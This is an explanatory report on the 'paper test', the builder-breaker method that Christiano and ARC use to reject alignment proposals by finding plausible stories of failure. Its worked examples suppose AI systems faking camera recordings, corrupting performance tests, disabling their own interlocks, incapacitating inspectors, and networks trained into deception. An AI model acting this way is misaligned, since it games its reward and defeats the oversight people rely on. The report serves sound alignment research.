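# Testing AI alignment proposals on paper by looking for a plausible story of failure

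## What the method is and where it came from

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers want. Much of the field's work consists of proposals for training systems to be safe. Researchers can test a proposal by building a small version and watching how it behaves, but some first test it on paper. They suppose that somebody has carried out the proposal exactly as intended, then look for a believable course of events in which the finished system is dangerous, or too expensive or weak for anyone to use. If they find one, they reject the proposal. This report calls the method the paper test. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it in a March 2021 essay on his research methodology, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded, adopted it as a working method.

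Later that year, Christiano gave Daniel Filan a small example on the podcast AXRP. Suppose somebody proposes an AI that considers possible actions, predicts what a camera will show after each one, and chooses an action that leads to smiling human faces on camera. The hope is that people smile when things go well. If the easiest way to get smiling faces on camera were to kill everyone and put smiles in front of the lens, an AI that followed the proposal faithfully would do that. The researcher can see this problem without writing any code or thinking the outcome likely. They drop the proposal and start on another, perhaps one that trains the AI to report everything it knows about the world, in the hope that its report will include the fact that the humans are dead.

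### Training, generalisation and alignment proposals

A modern AI system is usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers choose a set of examples and a score, called the loss, that is low when the network's outputs are good. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to lower the loss. Developers therefore control the examples and the score, but they have much less control over what the network computes internally to achieve a low loss.

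Generalisation is how a network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Two networks can do equally well on the same training examples and then behave differently on new ones. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that does well on its training loss yet acts unsafely in a different setting. The inputs may have shifted, an adversary may have supplied the worst possible prompt, or the developers may have specified the reward badly.

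Generalisation matters for alignment because people cannot grade everything they want an AI to do. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a network that answers questions about a guarded room. Its developers can train it on situations simple enough for a person to be sure of the right answer, but they want to use it in situations where no person is sure, so they depend on how it generalises.

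An alignment proposal is a training method meant to produce a system that does roughly what its developers want. Christiano calls this goal "intent alignment" and told Filan that an aligned AI is trying to do what people want it to do. Hubinger (2020) compared eleven such methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. They include iterated amplification, in which people judge an AI's work with the help of AI assistants, and AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

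### What counts as failure

In the paper test, researchers look for a plausible story in which an AI becomes "egregiously misaligned," Christiano's term for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Lesser faults, such as misreading a request or getting a sum wrong, don't rule out a proposal, because developers can find them and train them away. Christiano considers egregious misalignment an extreme and rather strange way for a machine to fail, and he thinks designers should be able to avoid it whatever turns out to be true about neural networks.

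Some readers of the essay objected to the word "strange" because they thought strong optimisation for almost any goal leads to this kind of failure by default. Christiano replied that insecure software is also the default in some sense, though each security hole comes from a mistake the designer could have avoided. When asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he said his gut reaction would be to wonder why that should be possible at all. The comparison matters because someone who thinks alignment is more like the bridge than the software has little reason to hope for a method that survives every plausible story.

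The test also requires an aligned system to be competitive with an unaligned one, because a machine that does nothing would pass a test of safety alone. This requirement goes back at least to Christiano's slides *Scalable AI control* (2017). There he starts from a "benchmark AI", whatever system actually works, and asks for an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the underlying techniques improve. If no such counterpart exists, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. He later called the starting point an unaligned benchmark, meaning the ordinary training method with no safety measures. The further an aligned system falls short of this benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

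A proposal is competitive if it costs only a little more than the unaligned benchmark and performs only a little worse. Hubinger scores these separately, as training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. There is no fixed threshold for "a little". Christiano says it matters a great deal whether an aligned method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the ordinary one, and he expects that researchers will have to measure such figures by experiment.

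A failure story, then, is a description of how a proposal, followed as intended, leads either to egregious misalignment or to an uncompetitive system.

### Christiano's procedure and ARC's version of it

According to his website, Christiano took a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC. In the 2021 essay, he describes his research as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm if it ends in egregious misalignment or in an uncompetitive system.

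A story is plausible here if someone could fill in its remaining details without contradicting anything known about the world, even if the story is improbable. The worst case is the least favourable situation that is plausible in this sense.

In the interview with Filan, he broke the work into finer steps. He begins by imagining a situation in which an AI tries to kill everyone despite every technique available so far. He simplifies that story as far as he can while keeping the disaster, then designs an algorithm for that case alone. If he succeeds, he looks for a single algorithm that handles every case he has collected, though he called this step mostly a formality at that stage. Then he looks for a new case that the new algorithm cannot handle. The work can be slow, and he had spent the previous three months on one case related to the camera example.

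Christiano and colleagues present the same alternation as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a counterexample, meaning a failure story detailed enough to defeat the strategy. One person can play both roles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced this work in *ARC's first technical report* and recommended it there as the clearest way to understand ARC's methodology.

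ARC also gives a shorter, two-sentence version on its page *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*. Its researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down", so they can rule out most algorithms on paper. This lets them consider many ideas quickly, but it "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML [machine learning] models". Real networks may have regularities that would make a proposal work even though somebody can tell a story against it. The wording was on the theory page in September 2025 and was still on ARC's home page, unchanged, in June 2026.

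ARC's research has since moved on. Christiano left for government work and came back as executive director in August 2026. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of why a network's internal computation produces its outputs, and to use them to predict how the network will generalise.

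The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still looks for plausible stories of failure in its current work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account of the current agenda, gives an example. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that a realistic observer learns nothing from reading its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore changed its plan, and now aims to watch the network throughout training and record structure as it forms, although nobody has reported a network that scrambled itself in this way.

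### Why a stricter goal might be easier to work on

Christiano grants that his standard is much stricter than the usual one and that there may be no algorithm that meets it. But he gives three reasons why it could be easier to make progress on the stricter problem.

One advantage of the method is speed. A researcher can reject an algorithm on paper with a single plausible story of how it fails, so they can rule out a bad idea in an afternoon and move on to the next. Knowing how the algorithm will behave in practice takes longer, because the researcher has to find out what networks actually learn under it, how they generalise, and how both change as networks grow.

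The stricter goal also justifies studying toy cases. An algorithm that has to work in every plausible situation has to work in the simple and extreme ones, which are the easiest to reason about. Christiano and colleagues rely heavily on such cases. They imagine an AI that predicts events with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. They admit that a real network would be far messier. But some reasoning could plausibly work this way some of the time, and nothing about the case is logically inconsistent or physically impossible, so a training strategy has to work in it. They add that it would be odd for a strategy to work with messy systems but fail with a tidy one.

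A reader of the 2021 essay doubted both of these reasons. The reader pointed out that accepting a proposal requires a claim about all plausible stories, which seems to require the same understanding of behaviour that the method was supposed to do without. The reader also raised the usual worry that solutions that work in toy cases will fail in practice. Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly until they have an algorithm for which failure stories are hard to find, and can stay with toy cases until something works in all of them. He thought both points were a long way off, and he left open how close such an algorithm would be to one that really works. The reply is fair, but it limits what he can claim. The method is fast only at rejecting proposals, and toy cases can rule a proposal out but can't show that it will work in practice.

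The remaining reason is that a method tuned to present-day networks depends on later ones resembling them. A researcher who considers a very wide range of possible failures has a good chance of finding a method that works, even without knowing what AI will look like or how quickly it will arrive. Christiano still argues for preparing in advance. In *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and he expects that people would then have months or years, rather than decades, to find a replacement. The same post also gives a slight reason to use forecasts, because Christiano rereads his 2016 guess about what transformative AI would look like and finds it a good description of 2026. If the broad shape of future systems is that predictable, researchers who avoid relying on any forecast may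 be giving up useful information.

### Precedents in computer science and cryptography

Outside alignment, the paper test most closely resembles the worst-case analysis of algorithms. Theoretical computer scientists often judge an algorithm by the input on which it performs worst. In Christiano's example, an algorithm takes random steps to explore a graph, which is a set of points connected by lines called edges. If the graph consists of two dense clusters joined by only two edges, the algorithm could wander around one cluster for a very long time before crossing to the other. The theorist tells this story of failure, identifies what went wrong, and repairs or replaces the algorithm.

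Worst-case analysis begins with a precise definition of failure, but alignment has none, so Christiano also appeals to the early days of modern cryptography. He suggests that the method used then could have been described as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. For example, a spy who cannot read an encrypted message might notice that it is identical to yesterday's and conclude that the orders have not changed. Cryptographers gradually turned such stories into formal definitions. One is semantic security, which requires, roughly, that anything an eavesdropper can feasibly work out from the encrypted message could have been worked out almost as well without it. Researchers working on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, likewise used intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could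 define either one.

Critics of the comparison with cryptography draw a more pessimistic lesson from its history. Cryptographers needed decades to refine "security" into the definitions they now use, and the earliest deployed public-key systems all turned out to be breakable. Alignment researchers may not have decades, and their experiments are harder to run. Christiano was not persuaded. In his experience, theorists can usually describe the possible attacks on a practical system quite easily, and the holes stay open because people don't care enough about security to close them. He did allow that concrete cases of expert analysis going wrong in subtle and surprising ways might make him more pessimistic. The disagreement matters for the whole method because, if experts usually miss attacks, surviving their scrutiny on paper is only weak evidence that a proposal is safe.

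The paper test also differs from both precedents in how fully a counterexample can be specified. A theorist can write out every edge of a graph on which an algorithm fails, and anyone who doubts the failure can run the algorithm on it. Nobody can specify a world completely, so Christiano and colleagues fill in only the details that matter. They note, for example, that who is president in 2024 has no plausible bearing on whether a training strategy works. Christiano accepts that the theorist therefore has a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, and that most of theoretical computer science moves quickly past the informal stage, where alignment has stayed. He still thinks the difference is mostly one of degree. Theorists rarely write out the full graph either, and one can make the important parts of a failure story quite exact, such as the formal language in which an imagined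 AI reasons and the order in which it searches for proofs. That seems right, but a finished graph settles the argument, while a failure story still requires someone to judge which details matter and whether the missing ones would fit, and two competent people can disagree about both.

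## Choosing how strict the test should be

Two people can agree about how a proposal might go wrong and still disagree about whether to reject it. To avoid this, they need to agree beforehand on which failures count and what the proposal may assume about the world. For example, when Christiano and colleagues test a method for training a model to answer questions honestly, they count only clearly wrong answers to straightforward questions, given when the model has the information to answer correctly. Christiano's 2021 essay, *My research methodology*, lets a proposal assume that the model is capable. He rejects any failure story that depends on the model being too weak, because nobody needs to align a model that can't use language or roughly understand what people want.

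### Five grades of strictness

A reader commenting on the essay proposed a five-grade scale. The table below applies each grade to a simple proposal that Christiano calls human feedback. In this proposal, an AI predicts the video each possible plan would produce, people rate some of these videos, and the AI searches for plans that people would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and uses them to make the cameras show a convincing fiction.

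| Grade | What satisfies the researcher | Verdict on human feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | A story about how the proposal works | Pass, because people prefer videos in which things go well |
| Typical-case | A hard search for failures, after which failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome | Pass for a weak system, probably reject for a very capable one |
| Worst-case | A hard search that turns up no plausible failure | Reject |
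| Ordinary paranoia | A hard search that turns up no logically and physically possible failure | Reject |
| Security mindset | The same, plus an argument that the proposal won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true | Reject |

Whether human feedback passes a typical-case test depends on how capable the system is. Christiano thinks this kind of cheating is pretty likely eventually, but he is far from certain and says it might take a long time. A typical-case researcher could therefore approve human feedback for a modest system and withdraw approval later. A worst-case researcher rejects it straight away because the story of failure is plausible.

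The three strictest grades give different verdicts only if the developers improve the proposal. Suppose they also send inspectors to a random sample of the places on camera. The AI's fiction could still go undetected if every inspector happened to visit a place where the video was genuine. After enough visits, a worst-case researcher might dismiss that coincidence as completely implausible. Under ordinary paranoia, it still counts as a way the proposal could fail, because it is logically and physically possible. Under a security mindset, the developers would also have to argue for premises such as "the AI cannot find out where the inspectors will go".

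The names of the two strictest grades come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a critique of his views, he took "security mindset" from computer security and holds that ordinary paranoia isn't enough to keep a system secure. The reader who proposed the scale expected many AI labs to stop at the naive grade and the better ones at the typical-case grade. The same reader placed Christiano's method at worst-case, but noted that it would count as ordinary paranoia under a loose definition of "plausible" and as typical-case reasoning under a strict one.

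Christiano replied that he doesn't see worst-case reasoning and ordinary paranoia as very different. He places them on a spectrum and sees no need for a firm line, because the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible as the work goes on. He sees the security mindset as the same method carried further. After a long search that finds no failure stories, a researcher can ask why they seem impossible and try to argue that none exist. He expects experiments to replace more and more of the theory by then. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on next, but two careful people could still disagree about a proposal whose only remaining failures are very strange.

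### Reasons for assuming the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, gives several separate reasons for choosing one of the strict grades. Shlegeris warns that people often confuse these reasons, and he wrote the essay after catching himself doing so.

One reason for a strict test is that the AI may be working against you. If ten smart people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden tricks, the AI will probably come up with a trick they miss. Harmful plans are a tiny fraction of all possible plans, but that doesn't protect you, because the AI is searching for them. If someone called such a plan far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is weird but still expect it, because a powerful search is selecting for plans like it.

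Sometimes most of the available options are bad even though nothing is working against you. Gradient descent isn't designed to produce dangerous networks, but Hubinger and colleagues have argued that it will probably produce a deceptive one, because training can end in a deceptive network in more ways than in a robustly aligned one. Shlegeris says that if half the networks gradient descent might find were aligned, we would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched is therefore disagreeing about what proportion of those networks are aligned, and the two sides should argue about that.

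Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse two situations. If a misaligned AI is looking for a way to get through its training, blocking some routes achieves very little, because it will use another. But if gradient descent could produce a dangerous network and almost never does, the risk is small, because the network will probably never exist. Researchers who confuse the two treat the possibility of a dangerous network as fatal to a proposal, however unlikely that network is.

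The paper test can look like this mistake. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if gradient descent might produce a dishonest model, regardless of how likely that is. They can defend this with another of Shlegeris's reasons, that they want as general a solution as possible. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew this was usually false, but the assumption was convenient because they would either find a method that also works in every easier situation or learn that people have to keep eavesdroppers out by some other means. Similarly, alignment researchers design some training schemes assuming that nobody can inspect a network's internals, because they want an alternative to inspection.

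If someone objects that the assumption is too pessimistic, Shlegeris would agree that the situation is surprisingly bad but try to solve it anyway, because he hasn't yet seen a convincing argument that his assumptions make the problem impossible. If they do make it impossible, the case for keeping all of them is much weaker.

Researchers may also assume the worst because they want to work where they can make the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of how much alignment progress people make minus how hard the problem is. The slope of a standard logistic curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 or 99 per cent. A little progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 or 99 per cent. This supports a strict test only for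 people who think disaster is unlikely, because they should prepare for situations worse than they expect, where the outcome is less certain. People who think disaster is likely should instead work on situations better than they expect.

The last two reasons are simpler. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. But he thinks there are probably a hundred dangers about as plausible as that one, and that some people should try to prevent them all. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested the other reason, which is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. For instance, a team that expects to finish its safety checks before a launch should probably expect them to run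 late. This optimism is a reason to lower one's estimate of a proposal's chances, but it hardly justifies rejecting the proposal over a single story.

One reviewer complained that the essay lists replies to the charge of being far-fetched without explaining any deeper difference between the arguments. Shlegeris includes a suggestion from Mary Phuong at the end that partly answers this. She separates when you should believe that things will go badly from when you should focus on situations in which they do. An AI that works against you is a reason to expect trouble, while wanting a general solution is only a reason to prepare for it. So a researcher who rejects human feedback because they want a general solution isn't predicting that human feedback will fail.

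### ARC's reason

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave a more specific reason. They feared that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone had time to develop a new one. For example, any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might fail very quickly once the systems become superhuman in important areas. Researchers might find this hard to study in advance and might get no clear warning until the danger was close. Rapid progress in AI would make these problems worse. ARC therefore wanted methods that work no matter how large models grow or what they learn.

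Christiano and colleagues' example of an AI that guards a diamond shows how the strictness of the test affects the verdict. The developers worry that the AI will tamper with the camera in the room, so they could install many cameras that watch one another. The researchers think this is a good precaution, but they don't want to rely on it. A sophisticated enough AI might fool all the cameras at once, and if the cameras were enough, that would be a lucky fact about that particular system. They also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

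This argument is most convincing for a method that people will have to depend on while AI is improving quickly, and much less convincing for a stopgap. If developers plan to use a method for a year, on a system they can test, and already have a replacement, its eventual failure with much stronger systems is not a good reason to reject it now.

### Arguing for a probability instead

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a version of the game that doesn't assume the worst. The builder argues that a proposal is probably safe and states every assumption behind that claim. The breaker can describe a plausible situation in which an assumption is false. The breaker can also present a case in which all the assumptions hold but the outcome is still bad. The builder then has to give a more detailed argument or admit to another assumption.

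Demski illustrates this with a builder whose argument requires at least one of several coin flips to come up heads. The breaker objects that they could all come up tails. In a worst-case test, that objection defeats the proposal however many coins there are. In Demski's version, the players work out the probability of all tails. With ten coins it is 1 in 1,024, which may be unacceptable if the result is a catastrophe, but with billions of coins it is small enough to ignore. The breaker may also argue that an unlikely counterexample is one of many similar ones, which together are too likely to dismiss.

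Demski wants the builder to use as few assumptions as possible, each as plausible as possible. If an argument depends on five independent assumptions and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent. Redundant arguments reduce this risk, so Demski suggests measuring the safety margin by counting how many assumptions can fail while at least one argument still holds. For example, if there are three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each using a different pair, then one argument still holds when any one assumption is false, so the safety margin is one. He warns that people can inflate this number by accepting weak arguments.

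The probabilistic version suits cases where people can estimate how often a failure would occur. It also suits the question of what gradient descent will find, where the risk depends on how common the dangerous networks are. It helps a developer choose between imperfect methods when a worst-case test would reject them all. It also gives the builder a way to defend a promising idea, which partly answers Alex Turner's complaint that the game drives researchers into a tiny, contorted part of the space of solutions. It works badly when an AI is looking for the failure, because the AI can make the failure more likely than it would be by chance.

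It also needs probabilities that people can trust. Demski allows the builder to test an assumption by experiment, but he admits to a bias against such tests because he doesn't see how to apply results from today's systems to far more capable ones with much confidence. If he is right, many of the probabilities will be guesses.

### Adding assumptions about the world

A worst-case test needs some assumptions too. When all of Christiano's algorithms look doomed and he can't think of a new one, he goes back to the failure stories and adds detail. He may then add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and throw out every story that violates it. He thinks researchers who do this should say exactly what they are assuming and why it justifies disregarding the failure.

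His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, from his 2019 essay of that name. The assumption is roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

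Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, while people with aligned AI control the other 99 per cent. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people can match whatever the unaligned AI does, so they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. Even if a proposal produces aligned systems as capable as unaligned ones, a breaker might object that an AI with a simple goal will outgrow one that has to serve complicated human wishes. The assumption rules that story out, so the builder only has to show that the aligned system is competitive.

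The assumption could easily be false. Readers of the 2019 essay pointed out that it may be easier to build AI systems and institutions for goals that are easy to check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. The argument also relies on the contest for influence being zero-sum, but an AI that cares little about destruction could gain influence by threatening it. Christiano himself is interested in how the assumption might fail. A proposal that needs the assumption has therefore passed the test only conditionally, and somebody still has to deal with the failure stories that the assumption excludes.

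Another reader of *My research methodology* thinks alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The reader blames the machine learning habit of designing algorithms to approximate a function without assuming anything about it. For an AI that acts in the world, the function is how its surroundings behave. Researchers with this habit won't even assume that a powerful body of overseers exists to help keep the AI aligned.

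The same reader had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which help overseers stay in control by making the agent less smart in specific ways. A failure story is still possible. An agent built to make paperclips might consider actions that would alter its own computer and remove the interlocks. It would choose those actions if it wrongly predicted that they would leave the computer untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan. The reader wants to assume that the risk of this misprediction is very low, and to support the assumption with simulations and experiments on trained models.

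That assumption can't rule out failure stories the way strategy-stealing does. If people can copy any strategy, a story in which they can't is false. But even if a misprediction is rare, a story in which it happens could still be true, and a worst-case test counts improbable stories. The reader's assumption fits Demski's version much better, because in that version the breaker can dispute how low the risk is and the builder can answer with experimental results.

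### Setting a cost limit

Researchers also have to decide how much extra cost they will accept, since an uncompetitive proposal fails the test. Suppose training the unaligned benchmark costs $100 million. If a safe method costs 1.01 times as much, most developers could afford the extra $1 million, and the method would pass. If it costs 101 times as much, or $10.1 billion, many developers would be tempted to do without it, so it would fail even if it were just as safe.

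A limit on computing power can rule out a proposal that might otherwise work. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up science until people understand everything the diamond's guard knows, and can therefore recognise any tampering. However, gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computing power than any process that people can follow. In their example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could take far less computing power to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Similarly, assistants that could teach people everything the guard knows might need far more computing power than the guard itself. ARC allows only slightly more than the benchmark, and assistants trained within that limit might not teach people the fact that would reveal the tampering.

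Christiano also wants researchers to measure how the overhead changes as models grow. An overhead of 1 per cent on a small model is not very reassuring if it doubles every time the model doubles in size. Until someone has these measurements, a proposal can pass the overhead requirement only provisionally.

The right limit also depends on what researchers assume about politics. According to Shlegeris, researchers seek competitive methods in large part because a method that works without coordination should also work with it, not because they believe the world will completely fail to coordinate on AI. If governments could force every developer to use the safe method, an overhead of 101 times would still be a heavy burden, but nobody would gain an advantage by avoiding it. A researcher who assumes effective enforcement can therefore keep some proposals that ARC would reject, but those proposals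 will fail if enforcement fails.

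## Writing a failure story and deciding whether it is plausible

Once researchers have agreed which failures count and how much overhead they will accept, they can start looking for a failure story. The game that Christiano and colleagues describe puts objections to a method in a fixed order, so both players know what an objection must contain and whose turn it is to answer.

### The order of play

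Suppose a company wants to train an AI to run a warehouse. The AI will order goods, direct the robots and manage the building's computers, and the company wants it to keep the shelves full. The danger is that it will let the shelves run empty and hide the loss. One round of the game could go like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method. Cameras film the shelves every night, and the AI earns a reward whenever the shelves look full.
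2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a possible world with the relevant details filled in. In this one, the AI understands the cameras well enough to change what they record.
3. The builder says what they hope the AI will learn in that world. They want it to keep the shelves full and leave the recordings alone.
4. The breaker describes a bad behaviour that the same training could produce. The AI could learn to make the recordings show full shelves, whatever is really there.
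5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

Step 3 is needed because we can't say that training has failed in a test case unless we can say what a well-behaved AI would do there. Christiano and colleagues therefore choose cases in which the intended behaviour is clear, and they would move on to less clear cases only after solving these.

At step 5, the builder can ask for more detail and look for inconsistencies in the breaker's answers, or argue that training would produce the intended behaviour. If the test case simplifies something, such as how people learn, the builder can name an important feature it leaves out and demand a test case that includes it. But the builder can't just reply that the scenario is improbable or that real networks are messier, because a worst-case test allows improbable cases.

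If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to find a new test case against the same method. If the breaker wins, the builder often gets another try at step 3 before anyone discards the method, and may borrow ideas from the breaker's bad AI. For example, to fake a recording, the warehouse AI has to know what the camera would have shown without its interference. The builder could say they hope training produces an AI that uses this knowledge to raise an alarm whenever a recording is false. The breaker then needs a bad behaviour that training could produce instead. When neither player can improve their answer and the breaker is still ahead, the builder has to propose a new method.

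In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to know which proposals work, but the builder is mainly responsible for not dismissing good proposals and the breaker for not accepting bad ones. Alex Turner complained, among other things, that people often hear the breaker's objection and conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) obviously won't work. He would rather they asked which training settings would make the objection true or false. Demski replied that the builder is free to make exactly that argument. Turner then said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. His warning is fair, because a group that skips step 5 will reject too much even though the rules give the builder a reply.

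### Why the breaker's cases go on a list

The builder and breaker are trying to establish that there is a proposal that is safe in every plausible world. In symbols, the claim is

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

where x is a proposal, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Checking the claim directly is hopeless, because a researcher would have to go through every world for every proposal. A comment on *My research methodology* points out that the following loop avoids this:

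1. Choose any proposal and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a plausible world in which the proposal isn't safe. If there is none, the search is over.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and look for a proposal that is safe in every world on the list.
4. Return to step 2 with the new proposal.

The researcher now has two easier jobs. In step 2, they take one proposal and look for a single bad world. In step 3, they consider many proposals but only have to check them against a few separate worlds.

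Computer scientists use this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs automatically. A "synthesize" step finds a program that is correct on the inputs collected so far, and a "verify" step looks for an input on which it fails, according to a University of Washington course page. Lecture slides from the same university credit the method to a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama and colleagues.

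Suppose a computer has to find a number c such that c × x equals x + x for every whole number x. It starts with the input x = 0, where any c works, so it might guess 7. The verify step finds that 7 fails when x = 1, because 7 × 1 is 7 and 1 + 1 is 2. The computer adds x = 1 to its list of inputs, and only c = 2 works for both. The verify step finds no input on which 2 fails, so the computer needed only two inputs on its list to find a c that works for every whole number.

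Suppose the builder has three proposals for the warehouse. The cameras proposal is the one described above. Under booked counts, inspectors open the boxes and count the goods on dates written in their diary, and the AI's reward depends on their report. Surprise counts work the same way, except that the inspectors roll dice each morning to decide whether to visit. The table shows how each proposal would do in four situations.

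| Proposal | AI can edit the recordings | AI can read the diary | AI can swap full boxes for empty ones | AI can do none of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras | Fails | Safe | Fails | Safe |
| Booked counts | Safe | Fails | Safe | Safe |
| Surprise counts | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The builder starts with cameras, and the breaker replies that the AI could edit the recordings. The builder switches to booked counts, which don't use recordings. The breaker replies that the AI could read the diary and fill the shelves only for the inspectors' visits. Without a list, the builder might go back to cameras, because reading the diary doesn't help an AI fool a camera, and the players could keep alternating between the same two proposals. With both situations on the list, only surprise counts are left. The breaker tries the other two situations, finds no failure, and runs out of ideas.

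The players didn't have to work out whether the cameras would detect empty boxes, because they had already rejected the cameras over edited recordings. If they had considered only an AI that can do none of these things, they would have accepted the cameras at once.

Surprise counts have worked in four situations, but many more are plausible. Christiano and colleagues worry about an AI that incapacitates the people who come to check on it and then writes their report for them. A breaker who thought of this would add it to the table as a fifth column, and surprise counts would fail there. A breaker who runs out of ideas hasn't proved that no failure story exists, whereas a computer can prove that no input makes a small enough program fail. Even for programs, according to the University of Washington slides, synthesis from examples often gives weaker guarantees of correctness than deriving the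 program by logical rules.

### From "something bad happens" to a story

A breaker can start with a trivial story: the method doesn't work, and then something bad happens. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says the search for stories is a way of finding out whether this trivial story is plausible, which he does by making it more and more concrete. In a slightly fuller version, nobody can control what the AI thinks, so in some new situation it decides to kill you. This version still doesn't explain how the AI thinks or why its thinking leads it to kill.

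He usually starts by saying what kind of model the training produced. The model has to behave well on the training examples and be dangerous somewhere else. He then tries to refute his own story by looking for another model that would do even better in training, or that gradient descent would find more easily. If he finds one, he has reason to think training would have produced that model instead, which makes the story less plausible. If he doesn't, he adds more detail to the story and checks again.

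For the cameras proposal, the breaker could say that the AI predicts what the cameras will record and acts to make the recordings show full shelves. The builder might answer that training would more naturally produce an AI that cares about the shelves themselves. But the reward depends only on the recordings, so that AI would get no more reward than one that cares about the recordings, and it would get less on any night when a stray box blocked a lens, because it would have no reason to move the box. The breaker still has to explain how an AI that cares about the recordings would cause harm. Once it can edit them, faking full shelves is easier than restocking, and the AI has a reason to stop anyone who might come and look.

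The breaker has to explain why training would favour the bad model, because otherwise they could defeat any method by making up an arbitrary model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". If all the training data came from earlier years, that model would get a perfect score. They don't use it as a counterexample because they think regularisation (standard techniques for discouraging needlessly complicated models) would rule it out in practice.

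A breaker can add detail to a failure story in several ways. In Christiano's story of how human feedback could fail, the AI fakes what people see on video. He suggests specifying how it fools them, perhaps by leaving security holes in some configuration files and sending an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He also suggests specifying how the fakery earns a higher reward. For example, an AI whose job is to design a computing cluster might corrupt the tests that measure the cluster's performance. He would also describe the training more fully, including details such as spending 10 per cent of the budget on human ratings.

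Some stories involve a plan that no human could understand, so nobody can write it down. One reader of the essay got round this by making everyone less intelligent. Some very dumb goblins train an AI with the intelligence of an average human to assemble furniture, and reward it for the finished pieces they see on video. Goblins lose track of objects that go out of sight. The AI works out that it can turn off its cameras and drag in furniture from the office next door. The goblins decide that it makes furniture by magic, and they keep replacing the furniture that disappears from the office. This version makes the deception easy to follow, but the breaker would still need to argue that a future AI would have the same advantage over us.

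If the details contradict one another, the breaker withdraws the story and goes back to an earlier version, as Christiano did when he realised that a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano becomes concerned when a story contradicts a clear assumption about reality that he might want to rely on, but not just because the story is strange. He thinks completely concrete and realistic stories are extremely hard to tell, so he expects them to feel stranger as he makes them more specific.

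He also doesn't insist on filling in every detail. Sometimes he has an argument that the missing details exist, for example that a big enough model could certainly carry out some calculation, even if he can't say how. At other times he is fairly convinced that they exist but has no such argument. The breaker therefore has a lot of freedom, and a builder who doubts one of these shortcuts should ask for the missing detail.

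### When to attack a whole family of methods

The breaker also has to decide how much to attack at once. A general idea such as "train only on examples where people are confident of the answer" could lead to many different methods. Christiano and colleagues have the breaker first look for a counterexample that defeats all of them. If the breaker has trouble finding one, the builder has to fill in more details, which helps the breaker because it is easier to tell a failure story about a specific method.

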